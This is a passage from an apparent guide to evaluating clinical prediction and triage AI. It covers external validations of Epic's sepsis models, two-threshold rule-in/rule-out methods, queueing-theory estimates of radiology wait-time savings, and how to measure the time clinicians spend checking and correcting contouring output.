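*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

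Over the study period, the model flagged an average of about 22 patients a day. Between 2 and 3 of them had sepsis, and the model missed more than 5 others who did. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

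Part of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but called its definition, which he said relied on billing codes, "imprecise". This matters to buyers because a model can be good at predicting which patients will be billed for sepsis but worse at predicting which will develop it.

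*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in two Houston emergency departments. It tested the same first version of the model, though writers sometimes cite it as a test of the successor. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits during 2023, about 20 a day. For sepsis in the six hours after the alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, positive predictive value was 31.4%, but that figure includes many alerts that came too late. Half of the patients with both sepsis and an alert had developed sepsis before the alert.

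Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old version.

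The sites differed in ways that an AUC does not reveal:

| Site | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Using Emory's threshold of 37 in Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. The study also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the patients became septic within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

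The workload remains heavy. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. They did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated in the usual way, from each patient's highest score. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, of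 whom 8 would have had sepsis.

That method gives the model an unfair advantage. It uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't know in advance which eight hours to look at, so Tuttle and colleagues also went through each stay hour by hour and tested whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

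The four-site study found better hourly results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference. The Boston team's averaging of separate AUCs for each hour since admission may also contribute, because sepsis is most common in the first hours and scoring new arrivals higher raises a pooled AUC. For judging alerts, the hourly approach is closer to what a nurse experiences.

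### Two thresholds and a grey zone

A single threshold sorts every case into flagged or unflagged, including cases the model can barely tell apart. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with two thresholds, called the safety-aware ROC. Clinicians first decide how reliable the model must be before anyone acts on its output alone, by setting a minimum positive predictive value for ruling disease in and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are healthy) for ruling it out. The method then searches the hospital's past cases for the lowest score above which the positive target is met and the highest score below which the negative target is met. Cases above the upper threshold go to the front of the queue, cases below the lower one go to the back or leave it, and a person reviews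 everything in between.

Stricter targets widen the grey zone, so a hospital can calculate how much human review each target would require. The clinic with 20 places works in the other direction, starting from the workload and accepting the reliability that results. A hospital should try both calculations, since staff who can read 100 scans cannot meet a safety target that leaves 150 in the grey zone.

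Kim and colleagues compared two mammography products on 1,000 past cases, 40% of them with cancer. The first had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. When the rule-out zone could contain no cancers, the first product cleared 167 cases and the second cleared 290. For targets below 95%, the first product's grey zone shrank faster. The second product could clear more cases at the 100% target despite its lower AUC because that threshold sits just below the lowest score the model gave any cancer. A few cancers with very low scores can therefore push the threshold down sharply while barely changing the AUC.

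The result is fragile for the same reason. A study could find no cancers among 290 cleared cases even if the true rate were about 1 in 100, and a threshold chosen to miss no cancers in one set of cases will probably miss some in the next. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such strict thresholds may be unstable, and call for larger studies at several centres.

A more serious problem is that low prevalence makes a target for negative predictive value easy to meet. One of the example policies, for high-volume screening, requires at least 99%. If 6 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, a program that cleared every mammogram would have a negative predictive value of 99.4% and meet the target. A screening service should instead limit the share of cancers it will accept missing, or set the target much higher.

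The two invented models also differ as tools for ruling out disease. Model A at its loose threshold leaves 162 of the 200 scans unflagged and misses one diseased scan every five days. Model B at its loose threshold leaves only 96 unflagged and misses almost one diseased scan a day. So although the clinic should buy B to fill 20 urgent places, it should buy A if it wants to take healthy scans off its radiologists' list.

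*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used a similar pair of thresholds on breast tissue samples. The researchers fixed both thresholds using past cases, then tested them on new ones. They kept the rule-in group small to avoid straining clinical resources. At one hospital, the lower threshold took 76.9% of the benign cases off the routine review list, with a negative predictive value of 95.3%. Nearly 1 in 20 of the removed cases was therefore malignant, which may be tolerable if pathologists still review those cases later but is a lot if they never do.

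### Choosing which findings raise a flag

Some products don't offer a single score to adjust. One example is the chest X-ray system studied in Greater Manchester in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026). It detects up to 124 separate findings, from a lung mass to a curved spine, but "cancer" is not one of them. The hospital has to decide in advance which findings move an X-ray up the reporting queue. Adding findings to that list moves more X-rays up the queue, much as lowering a threshold would.

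Bramley and colleagues ran the system on two groups of X-rays. The first came from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer whose X-ray report had described an abnormality. The second was 13,802 consecutive X-rays that general practitioners had requested in June and July 2024, and staff did not see the system's output for these. For each finding, the team divided how often it appeared in the cancer group by how often it appeared in the second group. A finding with a high ratio picks out cancers without flagging many other people.

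They then compared three lists. The first contained the 18 clinically significant findings with a ratio above 5, and the second contained all 41 clinically significant findings. For the third, radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians looked at the ratios and the likely workload, and settled on 32 findings. The daily figures below divide the two-month totals by 60 days, for all seven hospital trusts together:

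| List | X-rays prioritised | Prioritised per day | Sensitivity | Estimated cancers missed in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 findings | 10.8% | 25 | 90.8% | 13 |
| 32 findings | 21.6% | 50 | 95.9% | 6 |
| 41 findings | 37.9% | 87 | 97.3% | 4 |

Going from 18 findings to 32 gives faster attention to about 7 more cancers but prioritises 1,500 more X-rays, or about 210 for each extra cancer. Going from 32 to 41 gives faster attention to about 2 more cancers and prioritises some 1,100 more X-rays for each. The last step would be hard to justify in most departments, because when 38% of X-rays have priority, the priority queue is not much shorter than the ordinary one.

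The sensitivities are probably higher than a clinic would see in everyday use. The cancer group excluded tumours that the original radiologist had not reported, which are among those where help would matter most. The team assumed that cancers made up 1% of X-rays in the second group instead of counting them. It also built and tested the lists on the same patients. The cancer patients were 12 years older on average, so signs of ageing such as thin bones had high ratios. A purely statistical list could have prioritised X-rays because the patients were old, and the clinicians' review was a sensible safeguard against that. The researchers included staff of the companies that supply the AI system and its platform, but any hospital can repeat the calculation because the team has released its spreadsheet.

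### The case for the AUC

None of this makes the AUC useless. It is cheap, since a team can compute it from old data before anyone has counted appointments or agreed on a value of *p*. Its independence of any threshold, a weakness when choosing an operating point, helps in comparing products. Two vendors may quote sensitivities of 95% and 88% simply because the first set its threshold lower, and the AUC removes that difference, provided both models ran on the same cases. (Comparing the AUC of 0.86 near Boston with the 0.92 in Cleveland says little, because the patients differed.)

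A good workflow also cannot make up for a weak model. Suppose a model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for diseased cases and one for healthy ones. With an AUC of 0.63, like the first Epic model's in Michigan, the 20 highest-scoring of the clinic's 200 scans would include about 2 of the 10 diseased ones, compared with about 1 if the clinic picked 20 scans at random. The clinic could not find the other 8 without opening many more scans, whatever its threshold, silencing rules or staffing. With an AUC of 0.92 the top 20 would include about 7 diseased scans, and with 0.88 about 6.

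So the AUC usually ranks models correctly for a clinic with limited places, and a reversal like the one between models A and B requires curves of quite different shapes. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* found the same in a simulated programme to prevent hospital readmissions. Two models with AUCs of 0.854 and 0.728 led staff to see about the same number of patients, but the model with the higher AUC identified many more of those who would be readmitted and saved more money. The second Epic model also did better than the first at every threshold. If two good models differ in AUC by only 0.04, the number of cases each finds within the clinic's capacity should matter much more than that gap, but a gap of 0.2 should normally be enough to choose between them.

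Public records of regulatory clearance mostly give a buyer this kind of accuracy figure. For triage software, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of each clearance that typically reports sensitivity and specificity on past scans, often an AUC, and the time the software takes to send its notification. That time excludes the wait for a radiologist to open the scan. The test sets also tend to contain a far larger share of diseased scans than an ordinary day's scans do, which raises the positive predictive value.

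A hospital can still use such a summary to estimate whether it would get nearer 20 or 100 flags per day, by putting the published sensitivity and specificity into the formula with its own volume and prevalence. To compare products properly, it needs more than one operating point, so it should ask the vendor for the whole ROC curve or for permission to run the software silently on its own scans.

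## Calculate how a triage model changes waiting times

The alert threshold determines how many scans a triage model flags, but the time those flags save depends mostly on the queue. A hospital can estimate the saving before it installs the model, using a short calculation from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the theory to triage software by treating radiologists as the servers and scans as the customers. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) sets out the simplest version, and *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) extends it. The FDA researchers also released QuCAD, a free program that simulates the same queue with and without the model.

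The most important number is the traffic intensity, *r*, which is the arrival rate of work divided by the rate at which staff can do it. If 4.8 scans arrive per hour and each takes 10 minutes to read, one radiologist has 48 minutes of reading to do every hour, so *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, the queue grows without limit.

### The wait without a model

Suppose one radiologist reads scans in the order they arrive. Scans arrive at random, at a steady average rate. Reading times average *T* minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so short readings are common and long ones are rare.

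Under these conditions, the chance of finding exactly *n* scans in the department, waiting or being read, is *r*ⁿ(1 − *r*). The average number is *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 4 when *r* is 0.8. A new scan has to wait for all of them, at *T* minutes each. (The half-read one counts in full, because with exponential reading times the minutes already spent on a scan say nothing about how many remain.) So:

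Wait without a model = T × r / (1 − r)

With *T* at 10 minutes and *r* at 0.8, the average wait is 40 minutes, even though the radiologist is idle for a fifth of the day. Scans arrive in clusters, so they queue at some times and leave the radiologist idle at others. The wait climbs steeply as the department gets busier, from 10 minutes at an *r* of 0.5 to 90 minutes at 0.9 and 190 minutes at 0.95.

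### The wait when flagged scans go first

Once a triage model is added, the radiologist stops reading any unflagged scan when the model flags another, reads the flagged scan, and then resumes the interrupted one. Queueing theorists call this preemptive-resume priority. Thompson and colleagues chose it because evaluators of triage devices assume that radiologists open flagged scans immediately, which is the best case for the software.

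They used a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages across 82 FDA-cleared triage devices. With a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 19.4% of scans. The traffic intensity of the flagged scans alone, written *r*₊, is 0.194 × 0.8, or about 0.155.

A flagged scan waits only for other flagged scans, so the first formula still applies, with *r*₊ in place of *r*:

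Wait if flagged = T × r₊ / (1 − r₊)

This comes to 1.8 minutes.

Unflagged scans need one more step. Changing the order of reading does not change the amount of work, so the department still holds 4 scans on average. Flagged scans account for 0.18 of those, which leaves 3.82 unflagged. Little's law, a general result about queues, states that the average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. Unflagged scans arrive at 3.87 per hour, so each stays 3.82/3.87 hours, or 59.2 minutes. Subtracting the 10 minutes of reading leaves a wait of 49.2 minutes. In general:

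Wait if unflagged = T / ((1 − r₊)(1 − r)) − T

Lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology derive the same expression for any queue of this kind. The result is slightly longer than the waiting time a hospital would record, because it includes the average of 1.8 minutes that an opened scan sits partly read while the radiologist reads a flagged one. The time until someone first opens an unflagged scan is 47.4 minutes.

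The model flags 95% of diseased patients and misses 5%, so their average wait is 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2, or 4.2 minutes. Without the model it was 40. The saving is therefore about 36 minutes, the same figure that Thompson and colleagues show on a summary plot of the ROC curve. (Their text mentions a saving of "about an hour" at this traffic intensity, which is impossible for one radiologist whose patients wait only 40 minutes to begin with.)

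They also estimate how saved minutes affect outcomes for strokes caused by a blocked large artery, using a pooled analysis of trials. In that analysis, 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment came. At that rate, 36 minutes would mean less disability for about 9 patients in 100. This holds only if patients don't lose the saved minutes waiting in a later queue.

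### Who pays for the saving

| Group | Share of scans | Wait without model | Wait with model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 9.5% | 40 min | 1.8 min | −38.2 min |
| Diseased, missed | 0.5% | 40 min | 49.2 min | +9.2 min |
| Healthy, flagged | 9.9% | 40 min | 1.8 min | −38.2 min |
| Healthy, not flagged | 80.1% | 40 min | 49.2 min | +9.2 min |
| Everyone | 100% | 40 min | 40 min | 0 |

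As in the earlier example of the CT queue, triage only moves waiting from some patients to others, and the average stays at 40 minutes. Slightly more than half of the minutes saved for flagged patients go to healthy people with false positives, who gain nothing medically from an early read. The trade can still be good, since a nine-minute delay probably does a healthy person no harm, and having the scan read 38 minutes sooner may matter a great deal to someone with a bleed.

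Kleinrock's conservation theorem explains why the average wait is unchanged. *Priority queues*, by Virtamo, presents it for a server who finishes each job before starting the next. If each group's wait is multiplied by the group's share of the total reading work, the sum of the results is the same whatever the order of service. When all scans take equally long to read, the plain average wait is therefore unchanged too. When reading times differ, reading quick cases first can shorten the average slightly, and reading slow cases first can lengthen it. Diseased scans often take longer to read, because the radiologist has findings to describe and perhaps a doctor to telephone, so a triage model may slightly raise the average wait.

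Patients whose disease the model misses lose the most. They wait on average 9 minutes longer than they would without the software, and some wait longer still. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a university hospital's chest X-ray list using the hospital's own arrival and reporting rates. They describe the delays that missed cases can face at the end of the list as extreme and dangerous, and they tested a way to counteract them. One safeguard is a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan joins the priority group whatever its score.

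### Traffic often matters more than accuracy

The formulas combine into a shorter one. Unflagged scans wait longer than flagged ones by W/(1 − *r*₊), where W is the wait without a model, and here that difference is 47.4 minutes. A diseased patient gains from the model to the extent that it flags diseased scans more often than it flags scans in general. So:

Saving for diseased patients = (sensitivity − share of all scans flagged) × W / (1 − r₊)

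With the example's figures, (0.95 − 0.194) × 47.4 is 35.8 minutes. Accuracy determines the first factor, which cannot exceed 1. The second depends almost entirely on how busy the department is and has no upper limit.

A perfect model, with no false positives or false negatives, can save only about 4 minutes in a quiet department where *r* is 0.3, because the wait without it is 4.3 minutes. A model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% saves about 30 minutes in a department where *r* is 0.8. Comparing the two by AUC, or by sensitivity and specificity, would favor the one that saves less time where it is installed.

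Here is the average FDA-cleared device at four levels of traffic:

| Traffic intensity | Wait without model | Diseased patients' wait with model | Saving | Extra wait for a missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 min | 0.8 min | 3.4 min | 0.9 min |
| 0.6 | 15 min | 2.2 min | 12.8 min | 3.3 min |
| 0.8 | 40 min | 4.2 min | 35.8 min | 9.2 min |
| 0.9 | 90 min | 7.6 min | 82.4 min | 21.1 min |

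If the hospital sends a quarter of its scans to a colleague elsewhere, *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The average wait drops from 40 minutes to 15, and diseased patients wait 2.2 minutes instead of 4.2. The measured saving from the software also drops, from 36 minutes to 13, so a project judged on "minutes saved by AI" would score worse after a change that shortened everyone's wait.

A second radiologist working from the same list has an even larger effect. The standard queueing formula for several servers gives an average wait of about 2 minutes without a model, so adding a triage model could save at most those 2 minutes. A hospital may still reasonably buy the software because it is much cheaper than a radiologist, but a second radiologist would also help the patients whom the model misses.

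Prevalence has little effect on the time saved. If only 1% of scans show the disease, the same model at the same traffic saves diseased patients about 37 minutes, even though only 8% of its flags are correct. A predictive value of 8% is a serious burden for an alert that demands extra work, such as a bedside assessment for sepsis. In a reading queue, the radiologist would have to read the false positives anyway, so a false flag delays other patients somewhat but adds no reading. Radiologists may still lose trust in the flags if 11 out of 12 are wrong, and queueing formulas don't account for that.

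### If the radiologist finishes the current scan first

Many radiologists would rather finish the scan in front of them before opening a flagged one. Queueing theorists call this non-preemptive priority, and Virtamo derives the formulas for it. With exponential reading times and the same average for all scans, they become:

Wait if flagged = T × r / (1 − r₊)

Wait if unflagged = T × r / ((1 − r₊)(1 − r))

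If radiologists don't interrupt their work for flagged scans, a flagged scan waits 9.5 minutes instead of 1.8, because the radiologist is usually busy when it arrives. An unflagged scan waits 47.4 minutes to be opened, the same as when radiologists do interrupt their work. Notes from the Technion list the formulas for both cases side by side, and for low-priority jobs they differ only in the time spent interrupted.

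Under this rule, diseased patients wait 11.4 minutes on average, and the saving falls from about 36 minutes to about 29. The saving is always *r* times the saving with interruptions. The two are nearly equal in a crowded department, where *r* is close to 1, but at an *r* of 0.3 the saving falls from 3.4 minutes to about 1.

The 7 minutes lost at an *r* of 0.8 may be acceptable, because the formulas assume that a radiologist can return to a half-read scan with no loss of time or attention, which seems optimistic. At this traffic, the model flags almost one scan an hour. A sensible local rule might require radiologists to interrupt a reading only for conditions in which minutes matter, such as a blocked artery in the brain.

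### Moving along the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold catches more diseased patients but also puts more healthy ones ahead of them. The table below shows points along one ROC curve. The curve passes through the point used so far, assuming that the scores of diseased and healthy scans follow normal distributions with equal variance. Traffic intensity is 0.8, prevalence is 10%, and the radiologist interrupts other work to read flagged scans.

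| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Share of scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Saving for diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 40 min | 0 min |
| 1% | 71% | 8% | 0.7 min | 43 min | 27 min |
| 11% | 95% | 19% | 1.8 min | 49 min | 36 min |
| 20% | 98% | 28% | 2.9 min | 54 min | 36 min |
| 50% | 99.8% | 55% | 7.9 min | 79 min | 32 min |
| 80% | almost 100% | 82% | 19 min | 135 min | 21 min |
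| 100% | 100% | 100% | 40 min | – | 0 min |

The saving is zero at both ends of the curve, because all scans share one queue whether the model flags none of them or all of them. In between, each extra true positive saves a patient a lot of time by moving them from the slow queue to the fast one, while each extra false positive makes everyone in the fast queue wait slightly longer. Near the strict end, a small rise in the false positive rate moves many more diseased patients into the fast queue, but near the loose end hardly any are left to move, and the extra false positives just lengthen the fast queue.

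The saving changes by less than a minute between false positive rates of 11% and 30%, so the hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum. But it has reason to stay below the optimum, because moving from 11% to 20% saves diseased patients about 15 seconds more on average and makes unflagged patients wait 5 minutes longer, including the 2% of diseased patients whom the model still misses.

### What the calculation assumes

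The rate at which scans arrive varies through the day. The formulas describe the long-run average at one level of traffic, so a hospital should apply them separately to weekday mornings, evenings, nights and weekends. A whole-day average would hide the busy hours, when most of the waiting happens.

Waiting times also depend on how much reading times vary. If every scan took exactly 10 minutes, the wait without a model would be 20 minutes instead of 40. The saving from the model would also halve, to about 14 minutes, if the radiologist finishes each scan before moving to a flagged one. Real reading times usually fall between constant and exponential, but they can vary even more if one list mixes plain X-rays with complicated CT scans.

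A third assumption is that the flag appears as soon as the scan does. The AI system in the emergency brain CT study described earlier took 11.9 minutes on average, and a delay that long would reduce the time saved for each flagged patient by up to 12 minutes. In the quiet department, where scans wait 4.3 minutes, a radiologist would open most of them before the flag arrived.

Thompson and colleagues (2024) found that some complications mattered less. Very urgent cases that jump the queue with or without AI, such as those a doctor phones about, had almost no effect on the time saved even when they made up half of all scans, because they delay other patients about equally either way. The saving is larger where healthy scans take longer to read than diseased ones, because moving each healthy scan back then frees more time. Thompson and colleagues also assume that the model does not change how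 fast radiologists read, but suggest that this could be wrong for false positives, since a radiologist may spend longer looking for something that is not there.

### A check against hospital data

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared QuCAD's predictions with records from a US academic hospital that had installed software to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study used 11,252 chest CT scans from before and after the installation. It also used 527,234 records of finished examinations of all kinds to describe the queue, since the radiologists who read the chest scans also read many other examinations.

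An examination arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them. Scans with a clot took 12.1 minutes to read, and other examinations took 6.15 minutes on average. The researchers assumed that three radiologists were working. With several readers, *r* is the arrival rate times the reading time, divided by the number of readers, which gives about 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 outside them.

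| Period | Predicted saving for patients with a clot | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 29.6 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Nights, weekends, holidays | 2.1 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |

The software was the same in both periods, so traffic rather than accuracy can explain why it saved about eight times as much time by day. Differences in traffic may also explain why published studies of clot-detecting software disagree about whether it saves time.

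As a test of the exact numbers, the comparison is weaker. Any prediction between 6 and 38 minutes would have agreed with the working-hours result. The hospital's timestamps did not show how many radiologists were available, and the department's own estimate was three or four. With four, QuCAD predicts a saving close to zero in working hours, which would not have fitted. The agreement therefore rests partly on having chosen three. (By the standard formula, that fourth radiologist would have cut the average wait from about 35 minutes to about 2, for patients with and without clots.)

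The data were also rough. The researchers had to discard 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because staff had entered the scan time by hand and it was later than the report time. The system recorded when radiologists closed an examination but not when they opened it, so the researchers estimated reading times from the gaps between closures, and only for trainees. Within each day, an exponential curve fitted the gaps between arrivals almost perfectly, which supports the assumption of random arrivals. An exponential curve fitted the reading times of ordinary examinations nearly as well. It fitted those of scans with clots less well, probably because each trainee had read so few of them.

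Day-to-day variation is harder to handle. On about one working day in six, examinations arrived less than 1.6 minutes apart on average. At that rate, three radiologists reading at their usual speed would have had about 30% more work than they had time for, and the long-run formula gives no answer. Presumably they worked faster, called a colleague or left a backlog for the evening. A hospital that runs close to an *r* of 1 should treat any predicted saving as a rough guide.

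### Several models on one worklist

Most triage models detect one disease, but a worklist contains many. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA's program to cover several models and diseases at once. The extended program, multi-QuCAD, also lets the user choose whether radiologists interrupt their work.

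Their main examples use a queue of brain scans with one radiologist, 30 minutes of reading per scan and a traffic intensity of 0.8, which makes the wait without AI two hours. CT angiograms, which show the blood vessels, make up 30% of the scans, and 12.5% of those show a stroke caused by a blocked large artery. The other 70% are plain CT scans, of which 21% show a subdural bleed, between the brain and the skull. The 30–70 split is their own choice, because they found no published figures for it. The models' sensitivity and specificity, all between 91% and 94%, are averages from FDA-cleared devices.

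The first experiment uses only one model, which detects strokes. As the threshold falls, the time saved for stroke patients peaks at a false positive rate of about 20%, close to the peak in the table above. At that point, patients with subdural bleeds wait up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. If the threshold keeps falling until the model flags every angiogram, their delay grows to about 50 minutes.

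The delay for a patient whose scans the model never flags is the share of all scans flagged, multiplied by W/(1 − *r*₊). This gives about 11 and 47 minutes for the two thresholds, in line with the simulation. This time the stroke patients' saving does not return to zero even if the model flags every angiogram, because it processes only angiograms and stroke patients still move ahead of the other 70% of the queue.

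The second experiment adds a model for subdural bleeds, which raises the question of whose flags come first. Under what Mastrianni and colleagues call the priority protocol, all flagged scans form one group and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. Under the hierarchical protocol, the hospital ranks the diseases by urgency, and the radiologist reads flagged strokes before flagged bleeds. Putting their inputs into the formulas, for a radiologist who interrupts work, gives:

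| Set-up | Change in wait, stroke | Change in wait, subdural bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke model only | −109 min | +7 min |
| Both models, priority | −102 min | −104 min |
| Both models, hierarchical | −107 min | −102 min |

Adding the second model makes stroke patients wait a few minutes longer, and ranking the diseases removes most of that delay. The differences between the two protocols are small compared with the 100 minutes that both save, because at this traffic the flagged queue is short whatever order the scans are read in. The differences would grow if the models flagged a larger share of scans. A hospital that can't agree on a ranking can use the simpler protocol with little effect on waiting times.

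In the third experiment, 5.3% of the plain CT scans show subarachnoid bleeds, which occur beneath one of the membranes around the brain. No model is designed to detect them, though Mastrianni and colleagues rank them, for this example, as more urgent than subdural bleeds. Under either protocol, these patients wait about 24 minutes longer than with no AI, so the second most urgent disease in the department has the longest wait. Subarachnoid bleeds move up the queue only when the subdural model flags them by mistake. If that model's threshold is low enough, this happens so often that subarachnoid patients wait less than they would with no AI.

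Both effects follow from the rule that a group of patients waits less only if the models flag its scans more often than the average scan in the queue. In practice, software for bleeding in the brain is usually designed to detect any bleed, so it would also catch many subarachnoid ones. The rule matters more for conditions that have no software, such as an abscess or a swelling tumour.

Unflagged patients wait longer when the models flag more of the queue. At the hospital with the clot software, only about 1 examination in 200 would have been flagged, because most of the queue was other kinds of work, and everyone else would have waited around ten seconds longer on average. In Mastrianni and colleagues' third experiment, the two models flag 23% of scans. If a department with a 40-minute wait added models until they flagged half of the queue, unflagged patients would wait about 73 minutes.

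No hospital data have yet tested the version with several models. The team checked the formulas against a simulation, including one of an invented department with nine diseases and four models, and the two mostly agreed to within 10%. The team also assumes that the models make their mistakes independently and that no patient has two of the diseases at once. The two formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues print for the priority protocol apply to a radiologist who interrupts a scan when a more urgent one arrives, so anyone reproducing the calculations will need a textbook's formulas for a radiologist who finishes each scan first. The ratio they plot between the two ways of working, 1.25, is correct for a traffic intensity of 0.8.

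Multi-QuCAD has been in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* since May 2026. It is meant for developers estimating a device's effect and clinicians studying their own department's queue. The program offers only a simulation, with no formula to check it against, for departments where two or more radiologists finish each scan before opening a flagged one. This probably describes many hospitals. A hospital can check the simulation by running it without a triage model and comparing the predicted wait with the one in its records. If the two differ widely, the arrival rate, reading time or number of radiologists entered is probably wrong, and so is the predicted reduction in waiting time.

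## Measure the time people spend checking and correcting the output

A triage model changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read every scan themselves. Other clinical models do part of the work: they outline an organ, mark a possible tumour or draft a consultation note. A clinician then has to check the output, remove what is wrong and add what is missing. This human post-processing often takes much longer than the model does, so a hospital that wants to know what it gains should calculate:

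Time saved = manual time − (time spent waiting for the output + checking time + correction time)

Manual time is how long the same person would take to produce an equally good result without the model. Checking time is the time spent reading the output and deciding whether it is good enough, and correction time is the time spent changing it until it is good enough. Waiting counts only if the person can do nothing else meanwhile.

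If a task takes 20 minutes by hand and checking a model's output takes 3, even a perfect model saves only 17 minutes. If the clinician rejects the output and starts again, the task takes 23 minutes, 3 more than it would have without the model.

### Two models outline the same organ

Radiotherapy offers the clearest examples because the model's output is a drawing, and researchers can measure how much of it a clinician changed. Before treatment, a clinician goes through a planning scan slice by slice, outlining the tumour and the healthy organs around it that the radiation should spare. This work, called contouring, is slow, and many departments now have a model produce the first draft.

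Suppose an organ spans 30 slices, its outline is 12 cm long on each, and a clinician needs 20 minutes to draw it by hand. Two models each outline the organ in the background, so nobody waits, and the clinician needs 3 minutes to check either result. Model X outlines the organ on every slice, but half of the edge is drawn about 2 mm too far in, which leaves out 10% of the organ. Model Y outlines the organ perfectly but continues for ten slices past its end, which adds stray regions a third of the organ's size.

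Researchers usually score such outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If the organ has a volume of 100 units, X scores 2 × 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.95 and Y scores 2 × 100 / (133 + 100) = 0.86, so X looks clearly better.

To correct X, the clinician redraws half the edge on each of the 30 slices, which takes 12 minutes. To correct Y, the clinician deletes ten stray regions, which takes 1 minute. X therefore saves 20 − 3 − 12 = 5 minutes, and Y saves 20 − 3 − 1 = 16 minutes.

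In contouring, each small block of the scan counts as a case, and a false negative is a block of the organ that the outline leaves out. X's errors are all false negatives and Y's are all false positives. Dice gives every wrong block the same weight, so Y's 33 units of error count for more than X's 10, although Y's take one minute of labour and X's take twelve.

Two newer measures more closely reflect the editing a clinician does. Surface Dice applies the same formula to the edges of the two outlines instead of their volumes, and counts edges as matching if they lie within a set distance of each other, called the tolerance. Added path length is the length of line in the corrected outline that was not in the model's outline. It doesn't count the deletion of a stray region, which adds no line.

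| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Surface Dice, no tolerance | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Added path length | 180 cm | 0 cm |
| Checking time | 3 min | 3 min |
| Correction time | 12 min | 1 min |
| Time saved | 5 min | 16 min |

Surface Dice gets the order right here only because the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 3 mm, X's 2 mm error would not count and X would score 1. That score would be fair if clinicians leave 2 mm errors alone, but very misleading if they correct them.

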